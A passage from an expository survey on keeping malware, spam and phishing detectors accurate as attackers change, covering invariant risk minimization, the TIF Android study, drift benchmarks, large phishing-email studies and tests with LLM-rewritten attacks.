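The detector is now much less accurate than a coin toss. In the training data, the wording cue's accuracy fell by ten points between the periods. This drop was a warning sign, but pooling the emails hid it.

### Invariant risk minimization

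*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the periods separate and calls each one an environment. An environment can also be a country, a data source or any other set of conditions under which examples were collected. The paper's method, IRM, searches for a representation φ(x) for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For common loss functions, this means that E[y | φ(x)] must be the same in every environment, which is the condition Zheng and colleagues apply to malware.

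The wording cue fails this test. An email with the stock phrases has a 95% chance of being malicious in the first period and 85% in the second. Using both cues together fails too: if an email requests payment into a new account but lacks the phrases, the chance is 17% in one period and 41% in the other. The goal cue passes, at 80% in both. (So does a representation that discards everything, which is why the method must also keep the error low.)

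Finding the best representation under that condition means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1, which minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w=1} Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ].

Here Φ(x) is the detector's score for an item, and Rᵉ(Φ) is its average error in environment e. Minimizing these errors alone would be ordinary training with equal weight for each environment. The number w multiplies every score and is fixed at 1. The gradient ∇ measures how the error in environment e would change if w moved slightly, making the detector a little more or less confident on every item. A gradient of zero means that no such small adjustment would reduce the error. Squaring the gradient makes both positive and negative values add to the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error.

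The example illustrates the penalty. The label is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign, and the error is half the squared difference between score and label. On the pooled data, the best scores are +0.8 and −0.8 for the wording cue, and +0.6 and −0.6 for the goal cue.

| Detector | Error, first period | Error, second period | Gradients | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.08 and +0.08 | 0.36 + 0.0128λ |
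| Goal | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 and 0 | 0.64 |

The wording detector is too cautious for the first period and too confident for the second, so its gradients for the two periods have opposite signs. When λ is zero, its total is much lower than the goal detector's. Once λ exceeds about 22, the goal detector has the lower total. At moderate values of λ, a mixture of the two cues can have a lower total than either detector, but as λ grows, the best solution approaches the goal cue alone.

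Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated the effect with images of handwritten digits. They coloured each image red or green and trained models to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. On the test, a model trained the ordinary way reached 17.1% accuracy, one trained with IRM reached 66.9%, and one given only grey images reached 73.0%.

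In the email example, choosing the stable goal detector over the wording cue lowers accuracy by 15 points in the first training period and five in the second. The defender benefits from this choice only if the wording cue's accuracy falls below 80% after deployment. That depends on what attackers do, which nobody can predict from the two training periods.

### When attackers go after the goal cue

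The goal cue has been stable so far because nobody had a reason to change it. Once the new detector relies on it, attackers begin to notice that requests for payment into a new account get blocked. Half of the attackers who made this request by email now ask the victim to phone a number instead, and give the account details during the call. The share of malicious emails containing the cue falls from 80% to 40%, while the share of benign emails containing it stays at 20%.

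The detection rate drops to 40%, the false-positive rate stays at 20%, and accuracy falls to (40% + 80%) / 2 = 60%. The cue also no longer meets the definition of invariance, because an email with it now has a 67% chance of being malicious, down from 80%, and an email without it has a 43% chance, up from 20%.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) worked as intended, because the cue was perfectly stable across both training periods. More periods of the same kind would have strengthened the evidence for that stability without giving any better warning that it might end.

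### TIF: ten years of Android malware

Zheng and colleagues built TIF to apply invariant learning to Android malware. They claim that intent stays stable while implementations change, both within a single family over time and across families with the same aim. The two versions of the adware Airpush, for example, differ in how they keep running. Hiddad is a separate adware family with simpler code, but like Airpush it fetches advertisements from a web address and keeps showing them from a background service. A detector that learned those behaviours from Airpush might recognise Hiddad without having seen it.

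They first checked whether stable features exist. They trained a neural network on apps from 2014, using a list of each app's permissions, system calls, web addresses and similar items, and tested it on later apps up to 2021. The ten features that best separated malicious from benign apps in training continued to do so in the later apps. These features included a call that runs system commands and the permission to see which apps are running. The detector's performance still declined, because it relied heavily on other features whose usefulness varied over time.

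TIF divides the training apps by the month in which they appeared and treats each month as an environment. Training then has two stages:

- Contrastive learning gives each class several reference points and pulls every app towards those of its own class, while keeping the malicious and benign groups apart. Having several points per class leaves room for families that look nothing like each other.
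- The second stage continues this and adds an invariance penalty. Zheng and colleagues give each month its own multiplier w, where IRMv1 shares one. As written, though, their formula has the same value as IRMv1's penalty divided by the number of months, because every multiplier equals 1 when the gradient is taken.

The dataset holds 357,344 apps from 2014 to June 2025. Of these, 48,707 are labelled malicious because more than four antivirus vendors flagged them. Zheng and colleagues trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on all later ones. They applied TIF to three detectors that use different features. The scores below summarise monthly F1 over each year, with ordinary training on the left of each arrow and TIF on the right.

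| Features | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions, calls and addresses | 0.859 → 0.928 | 0.689 → 0.717 | 0.616 → 0.654 |
| Network of sensitive calls | 0.842 → 0.902 | 0.676 → 0.713 | 0.600 → 0.636 |
| Permission names read by a language model | 0.771 → 0.833 | 0.609 → 0.653 | 0.547 → 0.588 |

TIF beat ordinary training with all three sets of features and in every year, which is evidence that a detector can become more stable over time without new labels. But its scores still fell steeply, which would not happen if the features it relied on never changed. With the first set of features, TIF lost 0.274 between 2015 and 2025, while ordinary training lost 0.243. TIF started higher and kept part of its lead. Its score for 2017 was about the same as ordinary training's score for 2016, so at that point TIF had delayed the decline by roughly a year. A simpler method, which limits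 a linear detector's reliance on features with unsteady trends, started at only 0.824 but had matched TIF by 2021.

Most of TIF's early improvement came from learning a better representation of malware in general, and the effect of the invariance penalty depended on where contrastive learning was used. Zheng and colleagues removed the parts of TIF one at a time, again with the first set of features. Contrastive learning in both stages, without the penalty, raised the 2015 score from 0.859 to 0.913, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.928. For 2021, the system scored 0.720 without the penalty and 0.717 with it. The penalty did help in later years when contrastive learning was confined to the first stage, raising the 2021 score from 0.704 to 0.731.

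If the Hiddad argument is right, TIF should also help with families absent from training. It raised scores by 3.2% on these new families, compared with 5.8% on known ones. A shared aim seems to help the detector with new families to some extent, but with known families it also benefits from everything else their members have in common.

Zheng and colleagues also listed the features that mattered most to each detector. They note that TIF emphasises what adware needs to work, such as detecting that the user has unlocked the phone or installed an app, and checking for a network. These features were near the top of TIF's list for Hiddad, with the unlocking and installation signals first and third, but the ordinary detector ranked the same two signals second and third. For the Airpush apps in the training data, the top four features in TIF's list were all web addresses, two of them belonging to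 a commercial advertising library. An adware author can switch advertising libraries and still show unwanted advertisements, so these are surface features by the definitions used here. TIF's list gives somewhat more weight to features tied to intent than the ordinary detector's does, but both lists mix them with surface features.

These results concern only stability over time, because Zheng and colleagues excluded adversarial drift. The malware authors in the dataset had good reason to evade antivirus products, but they had never encountered this detector.

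### What the training periods can't reveal

TIF learned from the twelve months of 2014, and twelve environments may not be enough to expose every unstable feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a simplified model in which features combine linearly. In that model, IRM recovers the stable features if there are more environments than unstable features. With fewer environments, IRM's best-scoring solution always relies on unstable features.

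A detector trained to use only stable features can still rely on unstable ones if there are at least as many of them as months of training data. Suppose there are twelve unstable features and twelve months. The detector can give each feature any weight, and to look stable, the weighted sum must relate to the label in the same way every month. This gives twelve equations in twelve unknowns, which normally have a solution. The resulting combination passes the invariance test in every training month and lowers the training error, because it carries extra information about the label, but it fails in the thirteenth month. Android detectors have thousands of features, and although nobody knows how many are unstable, the number is probably well above twelve.

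Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result for nonlinear models such as neural networks. They construct a detector that behaves like the ideal invariant one on almost all the training data and like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. Its penalty is close to zero, so it scores almost the same as the ideal detector on the training objective. On data that differ enough from every training environment, it makes the same mistakes as an ordinarily trained detector. The proof shows that such a detector exists, but not how often training produces one.

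IRMv1 has a further flaw of its own, because it checks only whether scaling all the scores up or down would help. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied the same kind of two-cue problem as the email example and found a case where this check is too weak. The stable cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the unstable one agreed 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When the unstable cue's agreement then fell to 10%, the error was 0.18 for true invariance, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the idealised version of IRMv1. All three still gave the same yes-or-no verdicts, so the extra error came from their confidence in those verdicts. In this model, the flaw appears only when the stable cue is right more than about 85% of the time. The goal cue in the email example is right 80% of the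 time, so the flaw doesn't appear there, but it might with a more accurate goal cue.

IRM's performance also depends on how λ is chosen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared fourteen training methods on seven collections of images, training 58,000 models under identical conditions. With settings chosen using held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy and IRM 65.4%. On the coloured digits, which IRM's inventors had designed to show its advantage, the two scored 51.5% and 52.0%, averaged over all choices of test environment. IRM did clearly better on the digits, by 67.7% to 57.8%, only when the experimenters chose its settings using data from the test environment. A defender can't do this, because the data would have to come from attacks that haven't happened yet.

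The email example has the same problem. If the defender tries several values of λ and keeps the one that does best on held-out emails from the two periods, the wording detector gets 90% and the goal detector 80%, so the defender picks a λ near zero. If the defender trains on one period and checks on the other, the wording detector still gets 85% or 95%. Both procedures are sensible, but both choose the detector whose accuracy will collapse. To choose the goal detector, the defender has to believe that the wording cue, which slipped from 95% to 85%, will keep getting less accurate, even though every available accuracy figure favors the wording detector.

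Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, but their figures contain an exception. CORAL, a method that matches the statistics of features across environments, averaged 65.0% against 63.2% for ordinary training when they chose settings by leaving out one training environment at a time. They also caution that a negative result holds only for the setting tested. They tested image recognition, with changes such as photographs giving way to cartoons, so TIF's gains on malware don't contradict their results.

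More recent work has not resolved the main criticisms. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM as generalising poorly both in theory and in experiments. *Moment Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that matching gradients across environments, which is close to what TIF does, does not guarantee low error in a new environment. Zheng and colleagues concede that IRMv1's weaknesses "cannot be fully eliminated" but argue that a method tailored to one application can reduce them. Their results support this argument for the first years after training.

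### Gaming and real change

Invariant learning treats change as something that happens to the data. A separate field, strategic classification, starts from people who change their features *because* a classifier is judging them. In the usual model, a person with features x chooses the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

the benefit of the resulting verdict minus the cost of the change. This is the attacker's calculation from the section on evasion costs, applied to anyone who faces a decision.

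Some of the changes people make in response to a classifier are welcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond to the rule improve, and the company gets better programmers. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, applicants can raise their scores without getting any better. The paper calls a response "improvement" if it changes the true label and "gaming" if it changes only the prediction. Only changes to something that causes the label can be improvement, and the paper proves that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires finding out what causes what.

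Using features that cause the outcome can also make a classifier robust. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income might affect repayment directly, while education might correlate with repayment only because both depend on family background. The paper proves that a sufficiently strict rule based on causal features alone can reach zero error after people respond to it, because applicants near the threshold raise their incomes until they really will repay. The result requires that applicants can change their features enough and that hidden factors make the outcome uncertain only within a limited range. Under those conditions, it still holds when applicants can make larger changes, which is the property a defender most needs against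 determined attackers. The supporting experiments use synthetic data.

In fraud, cause and effect run the other way. The thief's intent causes the email to Dana, and nothing in the email causes the intent. Removing the urgent tone or the new account number doesn't make the thief more honest, so if the label is the author's intent, every such edit is gaming. In the theory behind IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a predictor is invariant under every valid change to the other variables only if it uses the direct causes of the label and nothing else. The email contains no direct causes of intent, so any stability a goal cue has must come from somewhere else.

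A feature can stay stable because the attack needs it. Suppose the label describes what an email does, so that an email counts as malicious if obeying it sends money to someone who is owed nothing. The request for payment is then part of what makes the email malicious. If a thief deletes the request and doesn't make it elsewhere, the email is harmless, which Miller and colleagues would count as a real change in the label. The request is therefore a conserved feature. A cue to the attacker's goal is hard to game when the goal requires it. Attackers can game other goal cues just as they can game wording, though doing so may take more effort.

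That condition is met only if the goal requires the cue in the very item that the detector inspects. The fraud requires Dana's payment, but the thief can ask for it by phone, and then the email no longer contains the request. Adware benefits from detecting when the user unlocks the phone, but the 2014 version of Airpush used a timer to show its notifications, so an author who wanted to drop the unlocking signal could use a timer instead. Urgency may well reflect what a thief wants, but a thief who is willing to wait can leave it out.

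A quick check of the training data can show that an attacker's goal does not require a cue. If the goal required it, every correctly labelled attack would contain it. In the email example, the goal cue appears in 80% of malicious emails, so one attack in five did without it even before a detector gave attackers a reason to drop it. Attackers who later dropped the cue only had to copy those attacks. The check cannot show that a cue is required, because a cue found in every past attack may be a habit that all the attackers share.

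The apps in TIF's dataset are labeled malicious because antivirus vendors flagged them, and the vendors' products react to features of the app. A malware developer who removes the features those products look for can therefore get an app labeled benign even though it does the same thing to its users. TIF may appear to detect intent stably partly because it agrees stably with the vendors, and the accuracy figures don't show how much.

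### Ignoring changes that matter

If a defender goes too far in training a detector to ignore surface variation, the detector may also ignore changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that one can change what an image depicts without changing a neural network's internal response, and therefore its verdict. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a change that should not matter alters the verdict. They partly blame the standard training loss, which stops rewarding a network for using further evidence once a few features are enough to separate the training examples.

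Attempts to make a model robust can worsen the problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined image classifiers trained, or even proven, to keep the same verdict under any small change to the pixels. They found changes within the permitted size that made human judges see a different digit, so a classifier that kept its original verdict, as guaranteed, was wrong.

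If a detector is invariant over a set of changes 𝒯, and some change T in the set alters the true label of x, the detector must be wrong about either x or T(x). No amount of training data or computing power can prevent this error, because it follows from the definition of 𝒯.

There are many ways to get 𝒯 wrong for emails. Suppose a defender asks an LLM for a thousand rewrites of Northfield's honest invoices, labels them all benign and trains a detector to treat them alike. Some rewrites change "pay into our usual account" to "pay into the account below". To Dana, the first phrase means a routine payment and the second could be the start of a fraud. Because both are labelled benign, the detector learns to ignore the sentence about the account. A thief could then get past it by copying a genuine Northfield invoice and changing only the account number.

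Training across time periods can discard useful evidence in a similar way. If no attacker used a trick in the first period and almost all of them used it in the second, a cue for that trick might agree with the label 50% of the time in the first period, no better than chance, and 95% in the second. Under an invariance penalty, this cue counts as far less stable than the scam kit's phrases, which only moved from 95% to 85%, and a large λ would remove both. The formula cannot distinguish a new kind of attack from a passing fashion in wording. Someone who knows why the cue changed has to make that distinction, or the detector will be slow to learn the newest tricks.

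Testing a detector on rewritten attacks that keep their original goal won't reveal excessive invariance (ignoring changes that should alter the verdict). A detector that ignores the account number on an invoice would pass easily. Defenders also need to test it on pairs of items that look almost the same but deserve opposite verdicts, such as a real invoice and a copy with the thief's account number.

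## Testing on later data: drift in malware, spam and phishing

The direct way to test whether a detector stays accurate over time is to train it on old attacks and test it on newer ones. Researchers have often instead shuffled all their samples, trained on most of them and tested on the rest. A detector tested on malware from March may then have already learned from malware from June. The resulting score estimates how well the detector would do if attackers never changed their methods.

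### Rules for a fair test

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much the shuffling matters. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and reran two well-known detectors. Drebin feeds a long list of an app's yes-or-no features to a linear classifier, while MaMaDroid uses which of the app's functions call which others. The usual test, ten-fold cross-validation, splits the shuffled apps into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. Drebin had an F1 of 0.91 on this test and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the same detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32.

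Malware comes in families of closely related programs, which probably explains much of the gap. Shuffling is likely to put at least one member of each family into the training data, so the detector only has to recognise relatives of programs it has already seen. In real use, it also has to recognise malware from new families, which keep appearing.

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules:

- Every item in the training set must be older than every item in the test set. (The tests of TIF kept to this order.)
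- Within each test period, the malicious and benign items must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example because only the new ones call functions that Android had recently added.
- The share of malicious items in the test set must match the share that the detector would meet in use. For Android they settled on 10%, from estimates that ranged from 6% to almost 19%.

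Breaking the rule about shares can hide the whole decline. Pendlebury and colleagues also ran the time-ordered test with 90% malware in both the training and the test set, close to the 86% behind MaMaDroid's best published score:

| Test | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Time-ordered, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

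The high scores in the last row are almost no evidence of a good detector. On a test set with 90% malware, a "detector" that flags every app has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, and therefore an F1 of 0.95.

Even the realistic scores may be a little too high. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the source collection, and these are probably the hardest to classify.

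### Measuring the decline month by month

One F1 score for two years doesn't show when a detector stopped working. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate the score for each month separately, and then summarise the curve in a number called area under time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₖ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

Here N is the number of test periods and f(xₖ) is the score in period k. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results, so a detector with a perfect score in every period has an AUT of 1.

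Suppose a detector's F1 over four months is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the mean of those averages is the AUT, 0.70. A detector that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT. The declining detector is better for a company that retrains every two months, because it scores higher in the first two, but a company that never retrains should prefer the steady one, which will still be working in month five. AUT is useful for ranking detectors over a fixed period, but a defender also needs the monthly scores.

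Among real detectors, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58 over 24 months, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network that used Drebin's features 0.64. Drebin did better than the neural network for the first few months and then fell behind. MaMaDroid came last, although its best score in the original papers was the highest of the three.

The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even when they are retrained on newer apps.

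### Larger malware collections

Three years is a short period for studying drift, and newer benchmarks cover longer ones. *LAMDA* (2025) contains over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. They include 1,380 malware families and 150,000 "singletons", malicious apps with no relatives in the collection. The singletons are valuable because a detector can't catch them by recognising a family.

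About 37% of the apps in LAMDA are malware, well above the 10% that Pendlebury and colleagues considered realistic. F1 depends on that share, so a defender comparing F1 scores from two drift benchmarks first has to adjust for differences in it.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, assembled what they believe is the largest Android benchmark to describe each app through several kinds of data. A defender might combine these kinds of data in the hope that one will keep working when another fails. Kamol and colleagues found that agreement between them declines over time. Combining them may still help, but once they disagree, the defender needs fresh labels to find out which one to trust.

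These benchmarks measure how fast detectors get worse, but researchers can't tell from a "malicious" or "benign" label which part of an attack changed. To find out, they have to label the story and the request separately, as one group has now done for phishing.

### What 2.9 million phishing emails ask for

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3.8 million emails that members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, reported between June 2025 and June 2026. Removing duplicates and incomplete messages left 2.9 million. GPT-5.1 labelled each email's theme (the story it tells), the action it requests and the kind of organisation it impersonates. On a sample that two security researchers labelled by hand, the model's F1 was between 0.98 and 0.99 for all three labels.

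The stories vary widely. The most common theme, promotion of a product or service, accounts for 21.3% of emails, followed by invoices (16.2%), account problems (12.9%), romance (11.9%) and rewards (9.9%), with ten rarer themes after that. The impersonated companies vary even more. PayPal leads the list with only 8.2% of the emails that impersonate a company. The requested actions are far more uniform:

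| Requested action | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Follow a link | 73.0% |
| Phone, text or use a messaging app | 13.6% |
| More than one action | 4.1% |
| Reply by email | 3.0% |
| Open or install something | 1.2% |
| Pay in cryptocurrency | 0.4% |
| No explicit request | 4.7% |

The request in a scam email depends on the story, although defenders of intent-level detection hoped that attackers would vary the story and keep the request. Park and colleagues found that 94% of romance emails ask the recipient to follow a link, compared with 18% of emails that pose as a boss or colleague, most of which ask for a reply. Invoice emails mostly ask for a phone call (59%), and about half of extortion emails demand cryptocurrency. A detector that learned from romance scams to look for a suspicious link would find one in fewer than one in five emails that pose as a boss or colleague.

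The request is also often missing from the message text. About 139,000 of the emails carried a PDF, and in 79% of these the PDF contained a request that the text lacked. Some had nothing in the body except the recipient's name. Images supplied the missing request less often. Of the emails with images, 43.5% had no request in the text, and an image supplied one in just over half of those cases. A detector that reads only the text can't use an intent-level feature in an attachment, however stable the feature is.

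Almost two-thirds of the phishing PDFs are invoices in a company's name that ask the recipient to phone. The phone numbers are easy to replace, like the spammers' web domains. Park and colleagues counted 44,344 different numbers, and the ten most common appeared in only 10.7% of the PDFs that had one. A blacklist would always lag behind new numbers, while a rule that looks for an invoice, a company's name and a request to phone would cover most of the PDFs. It would also catch some honest invoices with a customer-service number, but a collection that contains only phishing can't be used to estimate how many.

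### Ten years of invoice and account scams

Thirteen months of email is too short a period to tell whether any of this is new. Park and colleagues therefore turned to the Nazario corpus, a public collection of phishing emails, and labelled its emails from 2015 to 2025 in the same way. Two collections can differ just because different people gathered them, so the researchers first compared emails from 2025, the year in which the collections overlap. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For requested actions, the divergence between the collections was 0.022 for account scams and 0.031 for invoice scams, after an adjustment for requests to open attachments. The divergence between account and invoice scams within either collection was over 0.3. The two collections therefore look similar enough for the older one to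 serve as the history of the newer one, at least for these two themes. No other theme had enough emails across the years.

Account scams changed their wording between 2015 and 2025, but they asked recipients to follow a link about as often at the end as at the start. Older scams warned about mailboxes and mail servers, while recent ones threaten the loss of photos and files in cloud storage, so a detector trained on the vocabulary of 2015 would have performed worse over time. The request to follow a link appeared in between 90.2% and 98.7% of the scams every year, and no year-to-year change was statistically significant.

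Invoice scams went the other way. Their vocabulary changed less, with "download" giving way to details such as an amount and a date, and they kept impersonating organisations at a steady rate. The request changed:

| Year | Share of invoice scams asking for a link to be followed | What grew |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 86.5% | |
| 2018 | 57.1% | Opening an attachment, from 5.4% to 26.2% |
| 2024 | 54.1% | |
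| 2025 | 33.6% | Phoning or otherwise going offline, 46.9% (6.7% in 2015) |

More than five out of six invoice scams contained a link in 2017, but only one in three did by 2025, so a filter built in 2017 around invoices with links would have lost its main cue in most of them. The link counts as an intent-level feature, yet in these scams it was less stable over time than much of the wording. The change was also abrupt, with statistically significant shifts only in 2018 and 2025. A time-ordered test that ended in 2024 would have shown no sign of the 2025 shift, which was the larger of the two.

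The 46.9% figure comes from the Nazario corpus, which is much smaller than the collection of 2.9 million. In the larger collection, 59% of invoice emails send people offline, so the shift is unlikely to be specific to one archive.

The scams in these results changed the action they requested but kept the same final goal, two things that the word "intent" tends to merge. A person who phones to cancel a charge that never existed reaches the same sort of thief as a person who clicks a link.

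Park and colleagues labelled what the emails requested but did not follow the scams to their end, so the claim that the scammers' goal persisted is an inference. It is a safe one, partly because it is true by definition, since an email whose sender wanted nothing from anyone would not be in a phishing collection. This limits how much a detector can use the goal, which is sure to last but is mostly not visible in the email. The requested action is visible, but an attacker can replace it, just as Dana's thief could ask for the payment by phone.

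### Other collections and unfamiliar scams

Some email detectors appear to hold up much better over time than this history would suggest. *AURA* (2026) tested a detector year by year on phishing emails from the Nazario corpus, and its F1 ranged from 0.925 for 2025 to 0.979 for 2017. But the benign emails came from Enron, an energy company whose published emails date from the early 2000s, so every malicious email was more than a decade newer than the benign ones. This breaks the rule that both classes must come from the same dates, and the detector may have succeeded partly by distinguishing old emails from new ones.

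That shortcut is easy to learn. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, took six public email collections, including Nazario and Enron, and trained two simple word-based classifiers to guess which one an email came from. The classifiers were right 97% and 98% of the time. If one collection is all phishing and another is mostly legitimate, a detector can label most emails correctly just by recognising the collection. The features used by Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan's phishing detectors included dates, headers and other marks of particular collections.

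A stricter test is to train on five collections and test on the sixth. Logistic regression then had an F1 between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the collection left out, and a linear support vector machine had between 0.76 and 0.89. Detectors trained on a single collection were much less predictable. Variety in the training data thus helped even these simple models, which did not represent the purpose of an email.

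Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan also varied how common phishing was. Detectors trained on a high share of phishing still caught most of it at a fixed threshold, but their detection rate dropped sharply when the number of alerts was limited, as it normally is in practice because somebody has to read them. Detectors trained on a low share missed many attacks when phishing became common.

Larger models might be expected to learn what phishing is and not just what a collection looks like. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, examined three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one (trained it further on labelled examples) either on Enron emails alone or on a mixture of Enron, the older SpamAssassin collection and a phishing collection from around 2020:

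| Model | No fine-tuning, mixed test | Trained and tested on Enron | Trained and tested on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.588 | 0.783 | 0.665 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.913 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.705 | 0.809 | 0.838 |

Bobe and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends on both the model and the variety of its training data, but their scores support a narrower claim. Although the test emails were new to the models, they came from the same collections as the training emails, so Gemma's 0.913 shows that it can learn three styles of email at once, not that it could handle a fourth. The two columns for fine-tuned models also use different test emails, so some of Llama's drop may come from the mixture being harder.

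Another of their experiments bears more directly on intent. They trained the models to name red flags, such as an unusual request, a demand for credentials or an email with no prior contact, before giving a verdict. Mistral had the best score, 0.757, which was better than its score without any fine-tuning but worse than the 0.838 it reached with plain labels. Gemma also scored well below its own result with plain labels. The list of red flags included spelling mistakes and very short messages, so this was not a clean test of intent-level features.

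A collection can also be new because it contains a kind of scam that was absent from the detector's training data. Researchers can test for this by removing one scenario, such as romance scams, from the training data and then testing the detector on it. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, report that LLMs without task-specific training generalise better to unseen scams than fine-tuned models do. This is compatible with the large gains from fine-tuning that Bobe and colleagues found for Gemma, because those gains were on familiar collections. Fine-tuning may teach a model the patterns of known scams but weaken its broader knowledge of how people cheat each other.

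It is hard to guarantee that a test scam is new to an LLM, though. A scam missing from the fine-tuning data may have been described in hundreds of news articles in the model's pretraining data. To follow the rule that training data must be older than test data, the scam must be newer than everything the model was trained on, including warnings about it. If an LLM released in 2025 recognises phishing from 2018, that is weak evidence that it will recognise phishing from 2027.

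### Whom the attackers were trying to evade

As in the tests of TIF, the attackers in these collections were mostly not responding to the detectors that researchers later tested on this data. A cue that stayed useful for detection may therefore be hard to change, or nobody may have tried to change it yet.

The attackers did face other defences, and some of the drift is probably a reaction to them. A link scanner can't check a phone number, so filters may have pushed invoice scammers towards the telephone. Scammers may also have found that they are more persuasive in conversation. Park and colleagues measured the shift but not its cause. The cause matters to a defender because, if filters caused the shift, a new filter that targets phone numbers might cause another. The collection is also made up of emails that people reported, so it is less likely to include phishing that a mail provider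 blocked before delivery. Part of an apparent change in what attackers send could therefore be a change in what gets through.

Drift data are better for ruling features out than for confirming that attackers depend on them. If a cue fades although nobody was attacking the detector in question, attackers can evidently manage without it, and one who had a reason to drop it could do so sooner. A cue that persists is ambiguous evidence, even in the best case available, which is account scams. At least nine in ten of these emails asked for a click, every year for eleven years, while mail filters were checking links. But the filters looked for bad links and could not block every email that asks someone to follow a link to their account, because banks and online shops send such emails every day. A scammer whose link stopped working needed only another link, and had no reason to stop asking for the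 click. If a filter did start to penalise the request itself, account scammers could switch to the kind of request that invoice scammers already make.

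## Testing against rewritten attacks with the same goal

Later data contain only the changes that attackers happened to make. To test whether a detector still catches attacks after they are rewritten, researchers rewrite the attacks themselves, which LLMs have made easy.

The test has four steps:

1. Choose attacks that the detector flags, and fix its alarm threshold before anyone sees the rewrites.
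2. Rewrite each attack many times, with several models and several styles of rewriting. An attack and its rewrites form a family.
3. Throw out every rewrite that has lost the goal, such as a fake invoice that no longer asks Dana to pay the thief's account.
4. Measure the detection rate on the remaining rewrites, and the share of families in which every rewrite gets the same verdict. Honest firms use LLMs too, so the false-positive rate should include rewritten benign items.

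### What an attacker gains by retrying

Suppose a detector catches each rewrite of an attack 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the verdict doesn't depend on wording, all 100 rewrites get the same verdict, and an attacker whose first version failed gains nothing by rewording it.

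Real detectors fall somewhere in between. The three invented detectors below all catch 99% of rewrites and differ only in where their misses fall.

| Where the misses fall | Attacks with at least one of 100 rewrites getting through | Chance that two rewrites of an attack get the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every rewrite of every attack has a 1% chance | 63% | 98.0% |
| One attack in ten has a 10% chance per rewrite, the rest have none | 10% | 98.2% |
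| One attack in a hundred always gets through, the rest never do | 1% | 100% |

Comparing rewrites in pairs barely distinguishes the top two detectors, even though one is vulnerable to six times as many attacks. The share of families with at least one miss is more informative, as long as the tester reports how many rewrites each family had. For a given detection rate, the defender is worst off when misses are spread evenly across families, as in the top row.

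Testing a detector on only a few rewrites of an attack can make it look more reliable than it is. If it catches ten out of ten rewrites, its true miss rate for that attack could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The detector would have to catch about 300 rewrites in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

Agreement matters most when an attacker can retry in private. A malware author can test 100 versions against a copy of an antivirus product and release one that passes. If a mass phisher sends each version to a different person, about 1% of them get through, whichever of the three detectors is used. Dana's thief has less room to retry, because anyone who received 100 versions of the same invoice would find it odd.

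### Good words in spam

Spammers were altering their messages to get past filters long before LLMs. Many filters of the early 2000s gave each word a weight, positive if it was typical of spam and negative if it was typical of legitimate mail, and blocked any message whose total exceeded a threshold. A spammer could keep the sales pitch unchanged and add words with negative weights until the total fell below the threshold.

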